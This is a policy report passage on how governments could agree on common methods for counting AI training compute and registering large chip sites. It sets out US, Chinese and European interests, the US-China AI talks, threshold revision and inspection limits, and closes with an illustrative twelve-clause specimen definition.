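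The most realistic first step looks like agreeing on a common method for counting compute and declaring the chip capacity of large sites. Neither requires a government to give up anything it now does, and each makes the other more useful, because the number of chips a country declares limits how much training compute it can plausibly report.

### American, Chinese and European interests

The United States already defines advanced chips by TPP, so a hardware agreement in that unit would fit its law. It has several times as much AI compute as China, which gives it a reason to welcome a register and to resist a cap on capacity. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed using location-checking features in chips to keep them out of countries of concern, and criticized Chinese influence in international bodies that set technology standards. For models, the June 2026 executive order relies on cyber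 capabilities, not compute, so Washington might find a combined trigger easier to accept than a pure FLOP threshold. A 10^25 FLOP threshold has strong opponents in American politics, as the dispute over Anthropic's bill showed.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, calls for a unified system of computing-power standards and for more AI infrastructure in developing countries. Beijing already publishes its national capacity in FP16, so it has less to lose from a common unit than from a detailed register. Washington would learn from a register how many chips Huawei can produce and how many restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese data centres. China would probably want some relief from export controls in return. It would also have reason to reject monitoring devices built into American chips, as it has already summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20.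 In November 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

The choice between speed and memory bandwidth would divide the two countries most. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by speed and 1.2 by memory bandwidth. Negotiators can't know which measure helps them until they know how the agreement will use it. China would prefer to count its H20s by speed if the agreement capped capacity, but by memory bandwidth if it gave each country a voice or a share in proportion to its capacity.

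Europe's interest is mainly in models. The Commission has to read compute totals from American and Chinese developers, so it would benefit more than either country from a common counting method. Computing capacity matters less to it as a regulator, since most data centres are elsewhere. It has already written the most detailed counting rules, in the annex to its guidelines, and would presumably want other governments to start from that text. Europe also has leverage that the AI Act doesn't mention, because no agreement to track new chips would work well without the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

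### Talks and technical standards

Washington and Beijing held a first official dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade consultations in the United States, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides agreed to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

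US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US and China to be able to warn each other promptly of serious incidents involving their own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. As of 17 November, the second round of talks was still due.

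These reports cover incidents and general risks, not compute limits. The two governments could later use the same channel to give each other advance notice of large training runs, but they would need to count compute the same way.

Engineers have already standardised some of what such a count requires. The international standard IEEE 754 defines the usual 16-, 32- and 64-bit floating-point formats, so FP16 refers to the same format in China and the United States. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, large companies track their compute internally but have no industry standard for documenting it, although they share accounting standards for money, energy and carbon emissions. The international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, would be an obvious place to write a standard for documenting compute, since both American and Chinese standards bodies take part.

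The United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and several other governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. China was not a founding member. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has focused its joint work on testing what models can do. In its first exercise, institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in procedure could change the results. A similar exercise for compute would be simpler. Several institutes could each calculate the total compute for the same published model and compare their answers, and Chinese experts could take part without revealing anything secret.

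### Bargaining, outdated numbers and inspection

Rivals would certainly bargain over definitions, including how many H20s count as one H100. The best protection is to exchange the underlying data as well as the totals. If registers list chips by type and training reports list operations by stage and number format, each side can apply its own formula to the chips and add up the training stages it thinks should count. The parties then need to bargain only over the formula that triggers a duty.

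A shared threshold would also go out of date, and requiring consensus would make it hard to change. In the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a regular expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before.

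Even with an expert panel, a country that benefits from the current threshold can veto a change. The parties could instead agree on a default, such as a threshold that falls by a factor of three each year unless both vote to keep it. A limit of 10^26 would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A country that wanted no change would then need the other's consent. But by the second year, a site with 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in about 16 days, so the parties would have to improve detection on the same schedule.

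The parties also have to agree on when to relax a limit. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty because it had succeeded. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit. He suggests four months' notice for emergency withdrawal, which is about how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build. That would give the remaining parties time to respond.

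Definitions of hardware also go out of date. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* lists new designs, including chips with a single model built into the silicon. Such a chip might run that model very fast but be useless for training another, so its peak speed would overstate its value to a developer. An agreement would have to let technical staff rate new designs without renegotiating the treaty.

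The hardest criticism to answer is that a common measure means little without inspection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds no independent technical check on developers' figures in the EU, in Britain or under the former American order. Chips that measured their own computation would help. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that record its operations, but the company designed them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites estimates that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy in sufficient numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if hidden sites can't be found, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

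While inspection is impossible, there is good reason not to present an agreement on measurement as a limit on AI, but governments need not postpone the agreement. Inspectors need a definition before they can identify a violation, and negotiating one takes time. An uninspected declaration also has some value because it commits a government to a specific figure. If Beijing or Washington declared 40 large sites and the other's satellites found a 41st, the discrepancy would be hard to explain as a difference in method. The declaration would not help expose a 2-megawatt site, however.

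### A specimen definition

The following text is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it, and the numbers are examples that negotiators would have to settle.

**Training compute**

1. One addition or one multiplication counts as one operation, whether the numbers are integers or floating-point numbers and however many bits they have. A combined multiplication and addition counts as two.
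2. A model's training compute is the sum of all operations that a developer uses to set or change its parameters, from the start of pretraining to the latest update. It includes the operations used to generate and score attempts in reinforcement learning.
3. If the developer or an affiliate uses a model to generate training data, those operations count, including the ones behind examples it rejects. They count even if the developer publishes the data. Operations behind data from unrelated parties do not count, but the developer lists any such data that it bought.
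4. If a developer starts from existing parameters, the operations that produced them count once, however many copies it trains and merges. The training of a teacher model does not count, but the developer names the teacher and gives its total if known.
5. Discarded runs, tests of finished models and calculations repeated to save memory do not count. The developer reports them separately.
6. The developer reports the total by stage and number format before the main training run, and again when training ends. Each report gives a margin of error of no more than 30%. If the range includes a threshold, the parties treat the model as above it.

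**Covered hardware**

7. An AI accelerator is any chip that can train or run neural networks and has a TPP of at least 1,600, whoever made it and whatever its maker designed it for.
8. Each type of accelerator has two ratings. The first is its TPP divided by 15,824, and the second is its memory bandwidth divided by 3,350 gigabytes per second. An H100 therefore scores 1 on both.
9. A covered site is any group of accelerators that share a building or campus, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, if their ratings add up to 1,000 or more on either scale. Spare and switched-off chips count.
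10. If a maker has disabled part of a chip, the chip receives the ratings of the full version unless inspectors confirm that nobody can restore the disabled part.
11. Each party gives the others a register of its covered sites every 90 days, with the location, owner, main users, and number of chips of each type. Chip makers report every sale of 100 or more accelerators.

**Revision**

12. A joint technical committee rates new chips within 60 days of their release. The parties review the thresholds every year and the other clauses every two years. A party may withdraw with four months' notice.

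Most of the first six clauses follow the European Commission's annex, with three changes. Clause 1 adds integer operations, as California does. Clause 3 removes the exception for public data that a developer made itself, so a company can't reduce its total by publishing a dataset. The last sentence of clause 6 covers any model whose compute could reach the threshold within the developer's margin of error. With a threshold of 10^25 and a margin of 30%, a developer that reported 7.7 × 10^24 or more would be covered. With a margin of 10%, it could report up to about 9 × 10^24 before the rule applied, which gives developers a reason to measure carefully.

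Clause 4 is a compromise between counting all of a teacher model's training compute and ignoring it. If the developer names the teacher, the other side at least knows which model to look into. The clause would fail if the developer trained the student on a rival's model without permission, because the developer would be unlikely to admit it.

Clause 8 uses two ratings so that states need not choose between American and Chinese preferences, but this covers more sites. A data centre with 900 H20s has a rating of about 135 by speed and 1,075 by memory bandwidth, so it would appear in the register. Clause 10 would be contentious in China because it could treat every H20 as if it had the speed of an H100. The owner bears the burden of proof, but Nvidia, as the maker, has the evidence and would have to cooperate with inspectors.

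The limit of 1,000 in clause 9 is also a compromise. Satellites reliably find only sites at least ten times that size, so the parties couldn't enforce the limit from orbit. A site just below it could perform 10^25 operations in about five months, so clause 11 requires reports of much smaller sales. Lowering the limit to 16, as in the MIRI draft, would close most of that gap, but MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't monitor clusters of that size reliably. A government that signed the specimen text would know a good deal about the other party's large data centres and declared models, but would still depend on sales records and informants for everything smaller.
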